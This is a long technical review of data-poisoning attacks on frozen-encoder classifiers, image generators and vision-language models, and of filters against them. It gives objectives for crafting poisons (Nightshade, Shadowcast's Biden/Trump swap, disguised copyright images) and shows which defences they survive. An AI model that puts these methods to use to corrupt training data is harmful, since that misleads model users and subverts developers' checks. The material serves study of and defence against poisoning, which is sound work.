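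With software, the input must also be a program that still works. Researchers who study attacks on malware detectors use the term "inverse feature-mapping problem" for the task of finding a real program that has a chosen feature vector. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) explains that the function that turns a program into features is usually neither invertible nor differentiable. A frozen image encoder is differentiable, so an attacker working with images can at least use its gradient to search for an input.

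*A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (2020) gives the example of a detector that looks for n-grams, which are short sequences. An attacker can add a sequence to a program in several places, but in some of them the addition changes what the program does or stops it from running. Removing a sequence can be harder, because the program may need it.

Valid edits also have side effects on other features. Suppose the detector records which pairs of adjacent bytes a file contains, and the attacker wants to add only the pair BC. If the file ends in A, appending BC also creates the pair AB. Putting another byte between A and BC creates different extra pairs. If none of the possible extra pairs is already in the file, appending bytes cannot produce the chosen vector. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) lists side effects among the main obstacles, along with the lack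 of an inverse and the need to preserve the program's behavior.

Attackers can respond by searching among working programs from the start. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) formalises this approach. The attacker applies only changes that keep the program realistic, and chooses among them so that the features roughly follow the desired gradient. Another method mutates programs at random, then uses an evolutionary search to keep the mutations that work.

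*PAD* (2023) notes that programs rebuilt from altered feature vectors generally have different features from the ones requested, yet such programs have evaded real malware scanners. In its preliminary tests on Android software, these side effects did not noticeably weaken the attacks. Those attacks target a detector that is already trained, so any vector on the benign side of the decision boundary is enough. Gradient Canceling needs the combined gradients of all the poisons to balance those of the clean data, so it would probably tolerate side effects less well, especially if the same one appeared in most of the poisons.

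## Which attacks survive countermeasures

So far we have assumed that the victim trains on every image it receives. A more careful victim would first remove suspicious images, a step known as data sanitisation. Some attacks that badly damage an unprotected head do almost nothing after this filtering.

### Range checks and outlier removal

The filter that needs the least compute discards any image whose pixel values fall outside the range of real pictures. It requires no encoder or training, and it removes no clean data because the clean images define the range. The unconstrained Gradient Canceling (GC) poisons should all fail this check, since their values are about 100 times normal.

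Feature matching is a harder case, because only some of its poisons are out of range. Lu and colleagues tested the filter in the transfer setting. They removed the out-of-range images from the 1,500 poisons and trained a new head on the remaining data. The drops are in percentage points:

| Closeness weight β | Poisons removed | Drop before removal | Drop after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 181 (12.1%) | 21.53 | 7.21 |
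| 0.1 | 274 (18.3%) | 33.45 | 6.65 |

With β at 0.25, about an eighth of the poisons accounted for two thirds of the damage. Lowering β to 0.1 made the attack much stronger without the filter, but the added damage came from images that the filter removes. The remaining poisons did slightly less damage than those made at the stricter setting of 0.25.

The filtered attack still lowers accuracy more than decoder inversion, which lowers it by 5.11 points, and constrained GC, which lowers it by 4.40 points with all 1,500 poisons in place.

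Removing the outliers also weakens the evidence that the transfer setting is much easier to poison. Before filtering, feature matching with β = 0.25 did more than three times as much damage there as in the same-data setting. After filtering, it does 7.21 points of damage, compared with 6.30 in the same-data setting, where the pixel values were roughly normal to begin with. Constrained GC also does 1.90 points more damage in the transfer setting, so a modest difference remains.

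### Other encoders and datasets

Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other encoders and two other tasks, all in the transfer setting at a poisoning fraction of 0.03. The last column divides the filtered drop by the drop from freely chosen feature vectors:

| Encoder and task | Constrained GC | Feature matching, outliers removed | Share of free-feature damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.40 | 7.21 | 17% |
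| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 4.28 | 6.33 | 14% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.39 | 7.05 | 16% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 3.29 | 6.69 | 18% |
| ResNet-50, PatchCamelyon | 11.03 | 15.33 | 31% |

Feature matching beats constrained GC in every row, by 2 to 4.3 points. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the poisons that pass the filter do about a sixth of the damage that free feature vectors would, similar to the 17% in the same-data setting. The agreement across three encoders and two datasets suggests that the difficulty of finding normal-looking images isn't specific to the ResNet-18.

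PatchCamelyon, the set of lymph-node images, is again the exception. The filtered attack lowers accuracy from 79.12% to 63.79%. Guessing gives 50% on this two-class task, so the head loses more than half of its advantage over guessing. This is the most worrying of the filtered results because the task resembles real uses of frozen encoders more closely than CIFAR-10 does. However, the result comes from a single experiment, and the clean head already performs poorly on the task.

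Adding more poisons increases the damage even after filtering. On the vision transformer, the drop after filtering rises from 6.33 points at a poison fraction of 0.03 to 7.89 at 0.1, 15.04 at 0.5 and 19.27 at 1. Constrained GC causes a drop about two points smaller at each fraction. For feature matching on these additional encoders and tasks, Lu and colleagues report only results after filtering, so the share of the damage that the filter prevented is unknown.

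### Sever and unusual gradients

Sever, a filter that Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for unusual training gradients instead of unusual pixels. The victim first trains a head on all the data, including any poisons. For each training image i, the victim then computes g_i, the gradient of that image's loss at the trained head, and subtracts ḡ, the average over all images. These differences form the rows of a matrix, whose top singular vector v is the direction in which the gradients vary most. Each image receives the score

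((g_i − ḡ) · v)²

and the victim discards the images with the highest scores before retraining.

A frozen encoder keeps the amount of computation low. With the ResNet-18, each gradient has 5,120 numbers instead of about eleven million, and the victim can compute it from the stored feature vector.

Sever is a good defense against indiscriminate attacks that use few poisons. At the trained head, the poisons' gradients cancel those of the clean data, so with 3 poisons per 100 clean images, the average poison gradient is 33 times as long as the average clean one. Both averages tend to grow as the poisons move the head further from where the clean data would put it. A few very harmful poisons must therefore have large gradients that point in similar directions, and Sever gives such gradients high scores. If there are as many poisons as clean images, the two averages have the same length and the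 poisons need not stand out.

Lu and colleagues ran Sever in the same-data setting to answer a reviewer who had asked how to compare the noise in different attacks. *SaTML Rebuttal* gives the results at a fraction of 0.03:

| Attack | Drop before Sever | Drop after Sever | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GC on pixels, no constraints | 29.54 | 1.10 | 4% |
| GC on pixels, with constraints | 2.50 | 1.30 | 52% |
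| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 6.30 | 5.60 | 89% |
| Feature matching, β = 0.05 | 14.37 | 3.39 | 24% |

After filtering with Sever, the strongest attack on unfiltered data becomes the weakest. Feature matching with β = 0.25 becomes the strongest, although it did less than a quarter as much damage as unconstrained GC before filtering. An attacker who expects Sever would therefore do better with small pixel changes than with the large ones that suit unfiltered data. The range check reversed the order of the β settings in the same way, even though Sever does not use pixel values.

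Lu and colleagues suggest that the noise from feature matching may be harder to detect than the noise from constrained GC, but the evidence is thin. Sever recovered 1.20 points for constrained GC and 0.70 for feature matching. That half-point difference is small given that each accuracy, measured on 10,000 test images, has a sampling error of about a third of a point. The attacks differ much more clearly in the damage left after filtering, 5.60 points against 1.30.

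The test also helped the defender because Sever removed the same fraction of the data as the attacker had added, which a real victim wouldn't know. Removing too little leaves poisons in the data, while removing too much discards clean images, probably the unusual ones that are most useful for training the head.

### How well Sever works on other models

In their earlier work on MNIST, Lu, Kamath and Yu found Sever much less effective. The table gives the accuracy drops for their logistic regression on raw pixels, before and after Sever:

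| Poisoning fraction | GC without clipping | GC with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 22.79 → 12.81 | 11.28 → 9.66 |
| 0.1 | 63.83 → 59.79 | 26.77 → 25.53 |
| 1 | 67.01 → 65.01 | 28.99 → 27.89 |

Sever removed 44% of the unclipped attack's damage at a fraction of 0.03, but only 6% at 0.1 and 3% at 1, as the gradient argument predicts. After filtering, the clipped poisons still did less damage than the unclipped ones at every fraction. In the frozen-encoder test, the constrained GC poisons did slightly more damage after filtering than the unconstrained ones.

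At the same poisoning fraction of 0.03, 56% of the unclipped damage survived Sever on MNIST, compared with 4% on the frozen ResNet-18. Both models have a linear head, so linearity doesn't explain the gap. The unconstrained poisons for the ResNet-18 had extreme pixel values and may have produced more conspicuous gradients, but the datasets and target heads also differed. Sever's near-total success on the frozen encoder is a single result at one fraction, and may not hold for larger attacks.

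Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, gives a theoretical reason for caution about filters that look for a dominant direction. He studies backdoor poisons in a kernel regression, which serves as an exact model of very wide neural networks, and measures how sharply the loss curves as the input changes. The poisons add a spike to this curvature of size

Λ = R · (Δf)²

where Δf is the change they cause in the model's output and R depends on the kernel. For a linear model, R does not become small, so strong poisons leave a visible spike. For nonlinear kernels, R can approach zero while Δf stays large, and the poisons are then effective but undetectable by this measure.

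In his experiments on deep networks trained from scratch, the attack similarly began to succeed before the poison's direction became visible in the curvature as he increased the poisoning fraction. Sever examines gradients with respect to the weights, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. A model built on a frozen encoder also combines the two cases, because it is nonlinear in the pixels but its head is linear in the features.

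A defender can limit how much each poison can do instead of trying to find it. Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training data into k separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. Each poison lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If "dog" leads "cat" by 100 votes, the attacker needs at least 50 poisons to overturn the result.

Lu, Kamath and Yu tested a defence on MNIST that splits the training data into 3,000 parts and trains a classifier on each. At a poisoning fraction of 0.008, it reduced the damage to logistic regression from 8.25 to 4.21 points and the damage to a small convolutional network from 2.77 to 1.52. But each classifier sees very little data, and with no attack at all, the defence lowered the convolutional network's accuracy from 99.13% to 93.15%, a larger loss than the attack caused without the defence. Linear heads on a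 good encoder need fewer labels and might lose less accuracy, but these experiments did not include one.

### Distance to the class centre and nearest neighbours

Two other filters work on the feature vectors. A centre filter averages each class's feature vectors and discards a fixed fraction of the class's images, those farthest from the average. A nearest-neighbour filter finds the k training images with the closest feature vectors to each training image, and discards the image if its label is not the most common among those k.

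Checking an example's distance from its class centre can catch a feature collision, and so can checking its neighbours' labels. In the two-dimensional drawing used to explain that attack, the clean dogs lie within a distance of 1 from their centre at (2, 0). The poison labelled "dog" is at (−0.9, 2), about 3.5 from the dogs' centre and only 2.3 from the fish's centre. It is farther from the dogs' centre than any other "dog", and most of its neighbours are fish.

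In *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri and colleagues compared the two filters with a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around each class's features and discards whatever falls outside. They used CIFAR-10 and counted only sets of poisons that had succeeded without a defence:

| Filter | Collision poisons found | Clean images lost | Polytope poisons found | Clean images lost |
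|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |

The nearest-neighbour filter stopped every attack. The collision test used 16 sets of 50 poisons, each set in a full-sized training set, so the filter discarded about 300 clean pictures along with each set of poisons. Test accuracy was then 74.6%, the same as with the centre filter. The victim in this test retrained every layer of a small AlexNet, but the filter used the network's features from before retraining.

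The test of Convex Polytope used frozen encoders of eight designs. The victim had only 500 labelled images, five of them poisons. Accuracy was 93.9% after nearest-neighbour filtering and 93.4% after centre filtering.

The centre filter's uneven record is partly due to its settings. In the polytope test it removed a tenth of each class, or five images, and the base class contained five poisons. It found 509 of 510 poisons, so the five images farthest from the centre were almost always the poisons. In the collision test it removed 1% of each class, or about 50 of 5,000 images, and there were 50 poisons. It found only half of them because many clean images were farther from the centre, even though the poisons contained a faint copy of the target.

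The nearest-neighbour filter depends on k, the number of neighbours it checks for each image. Suppose n poisons surround a target among clean images of the target's class. Each poison has n − 1 others nearby, so if k is more than 2n, the poisons cannot form a majority of its neighbours. The victim doesn't know n, but Peri and colleagues found that a large k still works well. They recommend a value between one and two times the number of images in the largest class. Above that range, the filter starts to discard too many clean images, and accuracy falls sharply once k exceeds four times the class size.

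### What the filters cost against a stronger attack

Aghakhani and colleagues tested the same two filters against Bullseye Polytope. The victim again trained a head on a frozen encoder with 500 images, and the success rates are averages over 50 targets and eight encoders:

| Filter | Images removed | Success with 5 poisons | Success with 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42.5% | 57.75% |
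| Nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 36–39 | 20.5% | 49.25% |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 26–28 | 0% | 26.5% |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 22 | 27–31 | 0% | 0.25% |
| Class centre, farthest 10% | 50 | 0.25% | 37.5% |
| Class centre, farthest 20% | 100 | 0.5% | 0.25% |

The nearest-neighbour filter stops the attack once k is about twice the number of poisons, consistent with the counting argument. Raising k from 10 to 22 hardly changes how many images the filter removes, so there is little reason to choose a small k. Following Peri and colleagues' advice would give a k of 50 to 100 here, enough to stop both versions. The filter also removes about 21 clean images out of 500. Only a fifth to a third of the discarded images are poisons, which Aghakhani and colleagues consider poor precision.

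The centre filter works poorly when there are more poisons. With 25, removing 40% of the training data lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%. Removing 40% of a class of 50 removes 20 images, so at least five poisons would have remained even if the filter had ranked them perfectly. The remaining poisons also have more influence because the head trains on fewer clean images.

The nearest-neighbour filter can fail when the poisons outnumber the clean images in the target's true class, because each poison's neighbours can then mostly be other poisons with the same label. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most poisons passed the filter in this case and the attack still worked. This could matter where labels are scarce. The smallest version of the underwater dataset has 13 pictures per class, so 14 poisons would outnumber the target's class. They would also more than double the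 size of the class they are labelled as, which a victim might notice.

The filter also becomes less reliable when class sizes are uneven. When Peri and colleagues shrank the target's class, this happened once the class had less than about 70% as many images as the others. Copying images in the small class until it had as many images as the largest one restored almost perfect protection. It also raised test accuracy, by 8 percentage points when the imbalance was severe.

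A target that belongs to none of the victim's classes is harder to protect. Aghakhani and colleagues tried to make a CIFAR-10 classifier label photographs of flowers as ships. The training data had no cluster of flowers, so few of the poisons' neighbours agreed on a label other than ship. With k set to 50, the nearest-neighbour filter completely stopped the attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 target, but the attack on flowers still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it required a k above 150, and the filter then discarded more than 70 of the 500 images, including 45 clean ones.

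These are all targeted attacks, in which the poisons cluster around a single picture. In an indiscriminate attack, feature-matching poisons have many different feature vectors and take their labels from nearby clean pictures, so a nearest-neighbour filter might work less well on them. Lu and colleagues did not report testing either the neighbour filter or the centre filter in their frozen-encoder experiments.

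### Training the encoder to resist poisons

The most expensive defence changes the encoder before anyone builds on it. The reason it can help follows from the triangle inequality. If b is the base image, p the poison and t the target, then

‖f(p) − f(t)‖ ≥ ‖f(b) − f(t)‖ − ‖f(p) − f(b)‖

Suppose the base image and the target are 10 units apart in feature space. If small pixel changes can move the features by 8 units, the poison can come within 2 units of the target, but if they can move the features by only 3, it stays at least 7 away. The defender can increase this remaining distance by making the features less sensitive to small changes or by moving different classes further apart.

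*Pre-training Robust Feature Extractor Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* proposes pretraining an encoder to do both, and reports that this significantly reduces the success of several clean-label attacks. The protection would extend to every head that later users train on the encoder. They would not need to run a filter, but they would depend on whoever trained the encoder to have pretrained it this way.

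Peri and colleagues give figures for a more familiar method, adversarial training of the encoder, which solves

min over θ, max over δ: loss(x + δ; θ)

where θ stands for the network's weights and δ changes each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. With the resulting encoders, 98.6% of the previously successful Convex Polytope attacks failed, but average test accuracy dropped from about 94% to 85%. That might be acceptable where a single wrong prediction is very costly. Against indiscriminate attacks it looks like a bad bargain, since the victim loses nine points even if nobody attacks, and feature matching with normal pixel values costs only six or seven.

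Granziol finds a similar trade-off. He penalizes the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input and proves that this weakens backdoor poisons but also makes the model fit its training data less well. In his experiments, a stronger penalty always reduced test accuracy. Standard data augmentation (random cropping and flipping) helped considerably when combined with the penalty, but not on its own. For linear regression, the penalty amounts to a stronger version of the usual penalty on large weights, so a victim who trains only a linear head may gain little from it.

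### A newer filter based on frozen encoders

*TraceGuard*, the image-text filter whose results varied with the choice of frozen CLIP encoder, is based on the idea that a small set of poisons can redirect a model only if the poisons reinforce one another during training. This is similar to the gradient argument for Sever. The filter looks for signs of such reinforcement without training the victim's model. For example, it measures whether pairs with similar images also have similar texts, and how often a phrase recurs across the collection. It then ranks the pairs in several ways and discards those that repeatedly rank near the top. It does not need the poisoning fraction to set how many pairs to remove.

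Across 19 attack configurations, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean data. In 13 of them, the attack measure was at most 1% after filtering. The test closest to a classifier on a frozen encoder used PoisonedEncoder, which attacks the data used to train the encoder. The filter lowered its success rate from 100% to zero, but it also removed 10% of the clean data and reduced clean accuracy by 1.3 points. The tests used targeted or backdoor attacks, mostly on image-text models, so they provide little evidence about poisons that lower a linear head's overall accuracy.

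An attack can succeed even when a filter catches most of its poisons. With ToxicTextCLIP, the filter removed 91% of the poisons, but the attack's success rate stayed at about 94%. Removing every poison in a separate control lowered the rate to 1.55%, so the few that the filter missed were enough to sustain the attack. Conversely, when Lu and colleagues removed outliers from the feature-matching poisons, discarding 12% of the poisons prevented most of the damage. The share of poisons caught is therefore a poor measure of how well a filter works, and it is better to retrain the model and measure the harm.

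TraceGuard also missed the poisons from another attack, BadCLIP++, at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%, the range where an attacker with limited access would operate. It discarded 5–10% of the data in collections that contained no poisons, and 20% of the data in one that mixed several sources.

Most of the attacks in all these comparisons ignore the victim's filter, and attacks designed with a particular filter in mind can do better.

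### Testing on private data

Aghakhani and colleagues point out that a private, trusted test set makes indiscriminate attacks easy to detect. A set of 1,000 images would be enough to detect the 5.60-point drop that survives Sever, since the standard error at an accuracy of about 85% is 1.1 percentage points. With 100 images the standard error is 3.6 points, and the same drop could easily be due to chance.

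The victim may still not know what accuracy a head would reach without poisons. Because the encoder is frozen, training another head on stored feature vectors takes little time. The victim could therefore train one head with a supplier's images and another without them, then compare their accuracy on the trusted set. This would also help identify the source of the poisons. It would probably miss a targeted attack, since the single poisons in Shafahi and colleagues' InceptionV3 experiment never lowered overall test accuracy by more than 0.4 points.

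## Image generators and vision-language models built on frozen encoders

Many image generators and many chatbots that accept pictures also train one part on the output of a fixed encoder, though that part is far larger than a linear head. An attacker can also use the collision objective on these models, by altering a picture of a dog until the encoder's output is close to its output for a picture of a cat. The caption "a dog" still fits what people see, but training on the pair connects the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

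### The fixed encoder inside a generator

Most text-to-image models are latent diffusion models, which remove noise from a compressed version of a picture instead of from its pixels. In *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain why this design is prone to collisions. A pretrained autoencoder has an encoder E, which compresses the training pictures into latents, and a decoder D, which turns generated latents back into pictures. Both stay fixed while the diffusion network trains. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the encoder compresses the 786,432 colour values of a 512 by 512 pixel picture into a latent of 16,384 numbers.

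Training encodes a picture x as z₀ = E(x) and mixes the latent with random noise ε:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The timestep t sets the amount of noise, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 to 0 as t rises. The network ε_θ then learns to predict the noise by minimising

‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y)) − ε‖²

where c(y) is the encoded caption. The picture enters this loss only through E(x), so two pictures with the same latent and caption have the same effect on training.

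The loss is not convex in the network's weights, so the calculations used to find which linear heads an attacker can reach do not apply. The attacks described here skip those calculations and copy the features of an existing picture.

### Nightshade: changing what a word generates

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that even a huge training set contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of concepts each appear with less than 0.04% of the pictures. An attacker who wants to corrupt only what a model generates for "dog" therefore only has to outweigh the pictures of dogs and related animals.

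For a dog picture x and a cat picture a, Nightshade looks for a change δ that minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

F is the image feature extractor of a generator the attacker has, and LPIPS measures how visible the change is. The penalty is zero until the change exceeds the budget p. The cat pictures come from a generator, so they show typical cats and the poisons all push training in the same direction.

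Shan and colleagues attacked four models. They trained one latent diffusion model from scratch on a million captioned pictures, using its designers' original settings, which keep the autoencoder fixed. The other three were Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, which they trained further on new pictures (100,000 according to the main text, 50,000 according to the appendix). They do not specify which weights stayed fixed in these three. DeepFloyd generates pixels directly, without a latent encoder, so a collision in a fixed autoencoder cannot fully explain why the attack worked on it.

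An attack counted as successful when a CLIP classifier assigned the generated picture to a concept other than the one in the prompt. This happened less than 8% of the time with clean models, 70–80% of the time with 50 poisons for a concept, and more than 84% of the time with 200. An attack that only mislabelled pictures needed 500 to 1,000 poisons to work well.

The poisons also worked on models the attacker did not have. When 200 poisons made on one of the four models were used against another, the success rate ranged from 72% to 90%. The polytope attacks on classifiers mostly failed when moved to another model, but they had to produce one particular wrong answer for one particular picture. Nightshade's task is easier because any picture that the classifier does not recognise as a dog counts as a success.

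Poisoning one concept also affects related ones. When 100 poisons targeted a single concept in SDXL, the attack succeeded 76% of the time on its closest neighbours, such as "puppy" for "dog", and 5% of the time on distant concepts, which is no higher than for a clean model. Poisoning 250 concepts at once damaged the whole model, lowering the match between prompts and pictures from 0.33 to 0.24 on a scale where random noise scores 0.20. But that attack took 25,000 poisons, at least a quarter of the number of clean pictures in the update.

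The amount of clean data is the main limit on the attack. For the model trained from scratch, the attack needed poisons equal to about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept, so the number of poisons grew in proportion to the clean data. The three pretrained models had already learned from an average of 986,000 related pictures per concept. If the same ratio held at that scale, poisoning the original training would take about 20,000 pictures for a single word. The experiments needed only 50 to 200 because the poisons were part of a much smaller update. However, the damage lasts. A Stable Diffusion 2 model poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84% of the time after training on 200,000 more clean ones.

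### Shadowcast: changing how a chatbot describes a picture

A vision-language model passes the output of a vision encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this kind. They followed LLaVA's official fine-tuning recipe, which freezes the vision encoder and trains the language model with LoRA, a method that adds a small number of trainable weights.

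The attacker in their main experiments needs only the vision encoder F. Each poison x starts from a base image b and minimises

‖F(x) − F(o)‖, with no colour value more than 8 out of 255 from b

where o is a picture of something else. In one test, the base images show Joe Biden, the other pictures show Donald Trump, and the accompanying text correctly names Biden. The aim is for the trained model to name Biden when it sees Trump.

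The clean training data were 3,500 detailed picture descriptions. With 30 poisons, more than 60% of attacks succeeded. With 50, about 1.4% of the data, the model confused the two politicians over 95% of the time and mistook a check-engine light for a low-fuel light over 80% of the time. Its scores on two standard benchmarks barely changed. The attacker had not used any of the test pictures, whereas feature collision depends on having the exact target photograph. The attack probably works on new pictures because the poisons imitate many pictures of Trump and together cover the region of feature space where new ones fall.

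In two further tests, the goal was persuasion, such as getting the model to describe junk food as nutritious. The poisoned models did so in fluent text that human raters found coherent. The video game result is weaker than it looks, because the clean model already described playing video games as good for physical health for about half of the test pictures.

The attack was somewhat weaker but generally still worked when Xu and colleagues made the poisons with a different vision-language model. They did not test filters. Their training set was also small, at 3,500 examples, and a developer who fine-tunes on hundreds of thousands might dilute 50 poisons considerably.

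### Disguised copyrighted images

Nightshade makes a generator fail at something. Lu and colleagues use the same kind of collision to make a generator succeed at something it should not have learned. Under US law, a copyright claim requires that the accused had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. The obvious way to establish access is to look for the work in the training data. Lu and colleagues show how someone could hide it there, by minimising

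α · D₁(x_b, x_d) + D₂(E(x_c), E(x_d))

The disguise x_d should look like an innocent base image x_b but have nearly the same latent as the copyrighted image x_c. D₁ measures visible difference and D₂ measures the distance between latents. The weight α plays the same role as β in feature collision.

Their main tests use textual inversion, a way of teaching a generator a new object or style from three to five pictures. It trains only the embedding of one new word and keeps the encoder, text model and diffusion network fixed. In the easiest test, four photographs of a water bottle hid the letter "A", and the generator produced the letter when prompted with the new word. In other tests, three drawings of houses hid Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, and three watercolours hid the style of *The Starry Night*. An appendix extends the tests to DreamBooth, another personalisation method, and to training the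 diffusion network.

Lu and colleagues show example pictures but report no success rate. The harder disguises also needed carefully chosen base images. For *Sunflowers*, they drew the houses over a blurred copy of the painting, which kept its colours, but the disguise failed on a white background. They trained the generator only on disguises, so the tests do not show how many disguises it would take to affect a generator that also learns from millions of ordinary pictures. They leave that question to future work.

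Anyone who has the autoencoder and suspects that a particular copyrighted image x_c is hidden in the training set can easily expose its disguises. They can search the training set for images whose latents are close to that of x_c, then pass each one through the encoder E and decoder D. An ordinary image comes out looking like itself, but a disguise x_d comes out looking like x_c, because D(E(x_d)) ≈ D(E(x_c)) ≈ x_c. This check isn't available for a linear head on a pooled feature vector, because no good decoder exists for such a vector.

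### Perturbations as protection

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a tool for artists. They argue that artists otherwise depend on opt-out lists and files that mark sites as off limits to web crawlers. Companies can ignore both, and artists can't reliably find out when this happens. If scraped pictures might damage a model, companies have more reason to pay for a licence instead of taking pictures without permission. Artists can also agree on which concepts to poison, so that many small contributions add up. Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as a standalone application, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days.

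Two related tools, Glaze and Mist, are meant only to stop someone from fine-tuning a generator on 10 or 20 pictures by one artist, and they assume that most of those pictures are protected. Glazed pictures were hardly better than mislabelled ones at poisoning a base model, and a successful attack took about 800.

Model builders seem to have published little about perturbations. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, has argued that Getty Images' copyright lawsuit is an "overt threat" to the industry, according to the University of Cambridge, but that concerns litigation. A builder could still raise several objections based on the experiments. A poisoned base model gives wrong pictures to all its users, including people who had no part in collecting the data. The perturbation affects companies that ignore opt-outs and also those that respect them but pick up a reposted copy. Filtering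 also discards clean pictures. Lu and colleagues add that a company could accidentally collect disguised images and unknowingly infringe copyright.

The objection about reposted copies seems the strongest, since a careful builder cannot avoid the harm by behaving well. How strong it is depends on how hard the perturbations are to detect, and the evidence on this has changed a good deal since 2023.

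### Detecting Nightshade

Shan and colleagues tested several filters, with 300 poisons per concept. Discarding the pictures with the highest training loss removed 47% of the poisons and 10% of the clean data. With the remaining 159 poisons, the attack's success rate fell by less than 5%. A filter that compares each picture with its caption also caught 47%. It relies on a different encoder, whose features the perturbation hardly changes, so a poisoned picture of a dog still matches the word "dog".

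Anyone can download the protection tools, so a builder can run Nightshade on ordinary pictures and train a detector on the results. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) did this in *LightShed*. Their detector flagged 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and passed 100% of clean ones. At that rate, it would usually catch every picture in a set of 300 poisons.

In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) describe how LightShed works. Its autoencoder learns to ignore the content of a picture and output only the perturbation. If the output contains enough information, measured by its entropy, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the perturbation. Martin and colleagues also found that the changes made by Glaze and Nightshade are regular and closely follow the picture's own shapes, so a network can learn to predict them.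 Applying both tools to one picture made the changes easier to detect.

LightShed can clean poisoned pictures as well as detect them, so a builder can still train on them and the artist has no protection. Shan and colleagues had argued that detection would not defeat the purpose of poisoning, because a builder who discards poisoned pictures is doing what the artist wanted, but this holds only if the builder discards them.

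An artist could respond with a new version of the tool, but it would protect only pictures not yet published. *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey from August 2026, makes this point about protective perturbations in general. It also separates routine processing, such as resizing, from countermeasures designed with the protection in mind, and finds that the latter are "where protection claims most often collapse".

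### Removing perturbations without a detector

Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, compared ways of training on poisoned pictures, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 101 objects and scenes. One of their six poisons, the encoder attack, moves a picture's latent towards that of an unrelated picture, much as Nightshade does. The others work on the diffusion network's loss, or on both. The scores measure how closely the generated pictures resemble the clean originals, so higher is better for the person training:

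| Training pictures | No defence | Regen | PDMPure | JPEG | Safe-Zone Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Encoder attack | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Average of six poisons | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Regen and PDMPure are regeneration methods, which add noise to each picture and then use a diffusion model to remove it. Regen did not help on average, and PDMPure did about as much harm to clean pictures as the poisons did. Strong JPEG compression, which takes almost no computation, worked better than both. It discards fine detail, which makes up most of the perturbation.

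Safe-Zone Training compresses the images with JPEG, trains only on the noisier timesteps, where most poisons have little effect, and ignores errors outside the object of interest. Together, these steps brought poisoned pictures back to the level of clean ones. On its own, skipping the less noisy timesteps raised the score against the encoder attack only from 0.10 to 0.12. This makes sense, because that attack changes the latent before any noise is added. With JPEG compression first, the score reached 0.44.

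These results come from training a single word embedding on a few pictures, and the six poisons did not include Nightshade. Compression also does not always stop poisoning. Shadowcast remained effective in three of its four tests after JPEG compression of all the training pictures, and it became more effective in most cases when Xu and colleagues accounted for compression while making the poisons.

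By 2026, people could remove a perturbation without special software. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to general image models, including FLUX and GPT-4o, with prompts such as "Denoise the image". This weakened or removed all six protection schemes they tried, which included Mist and several watermarks but not Nightshade. For Mist, they also trained one generator on the cleaned pictures and another on unprotected ones, then asked people which output better matched the prompt. People chose the generator trained on pictures cleaned by GPT-4o in more than 80% of pairs. The study had only 15 participants, however, and GPT-4o may simply make attractive pictures.

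LightShed did poorly in the same comparison, where participants preferred the pictures from unprotected training over LightShed's in more than 85% of pairs. Its near-perfect detection of Nightshade therefore does not mean that it can clean every kind of protected picture. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to make one protection scheme resist their method by running the denoiser while creating the perturbation. Of the 17 pictures tested, only 17% stayed protected.

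*How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) similarly reports that Noisy Upscaling, which adds noise to a picture and then enlarges it with a diffusion model, removes most of the protection against style imitation.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

SDXL, the newest generator that Shan and colleagues attacked, came out in 2023. No test of Nightshade on a generator from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published, so it is unknown whether the attack still works on these newer models. Related research shows that a poison made for an old encoder can lose much of its effect on a new one.

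*Location Matters* (2026) tested a protection, made with Stable Diffusion 2.1, for photographs of faces. After that model was trained on the protected photographs, 97% of the pictures it generated contained no detectable face. The figure was 99% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The protection was weaker against SDXL, which has a retrained encoder. The figure fell to 69%, and a score for resemblance to the real person rose from 0.07 to 0.56.

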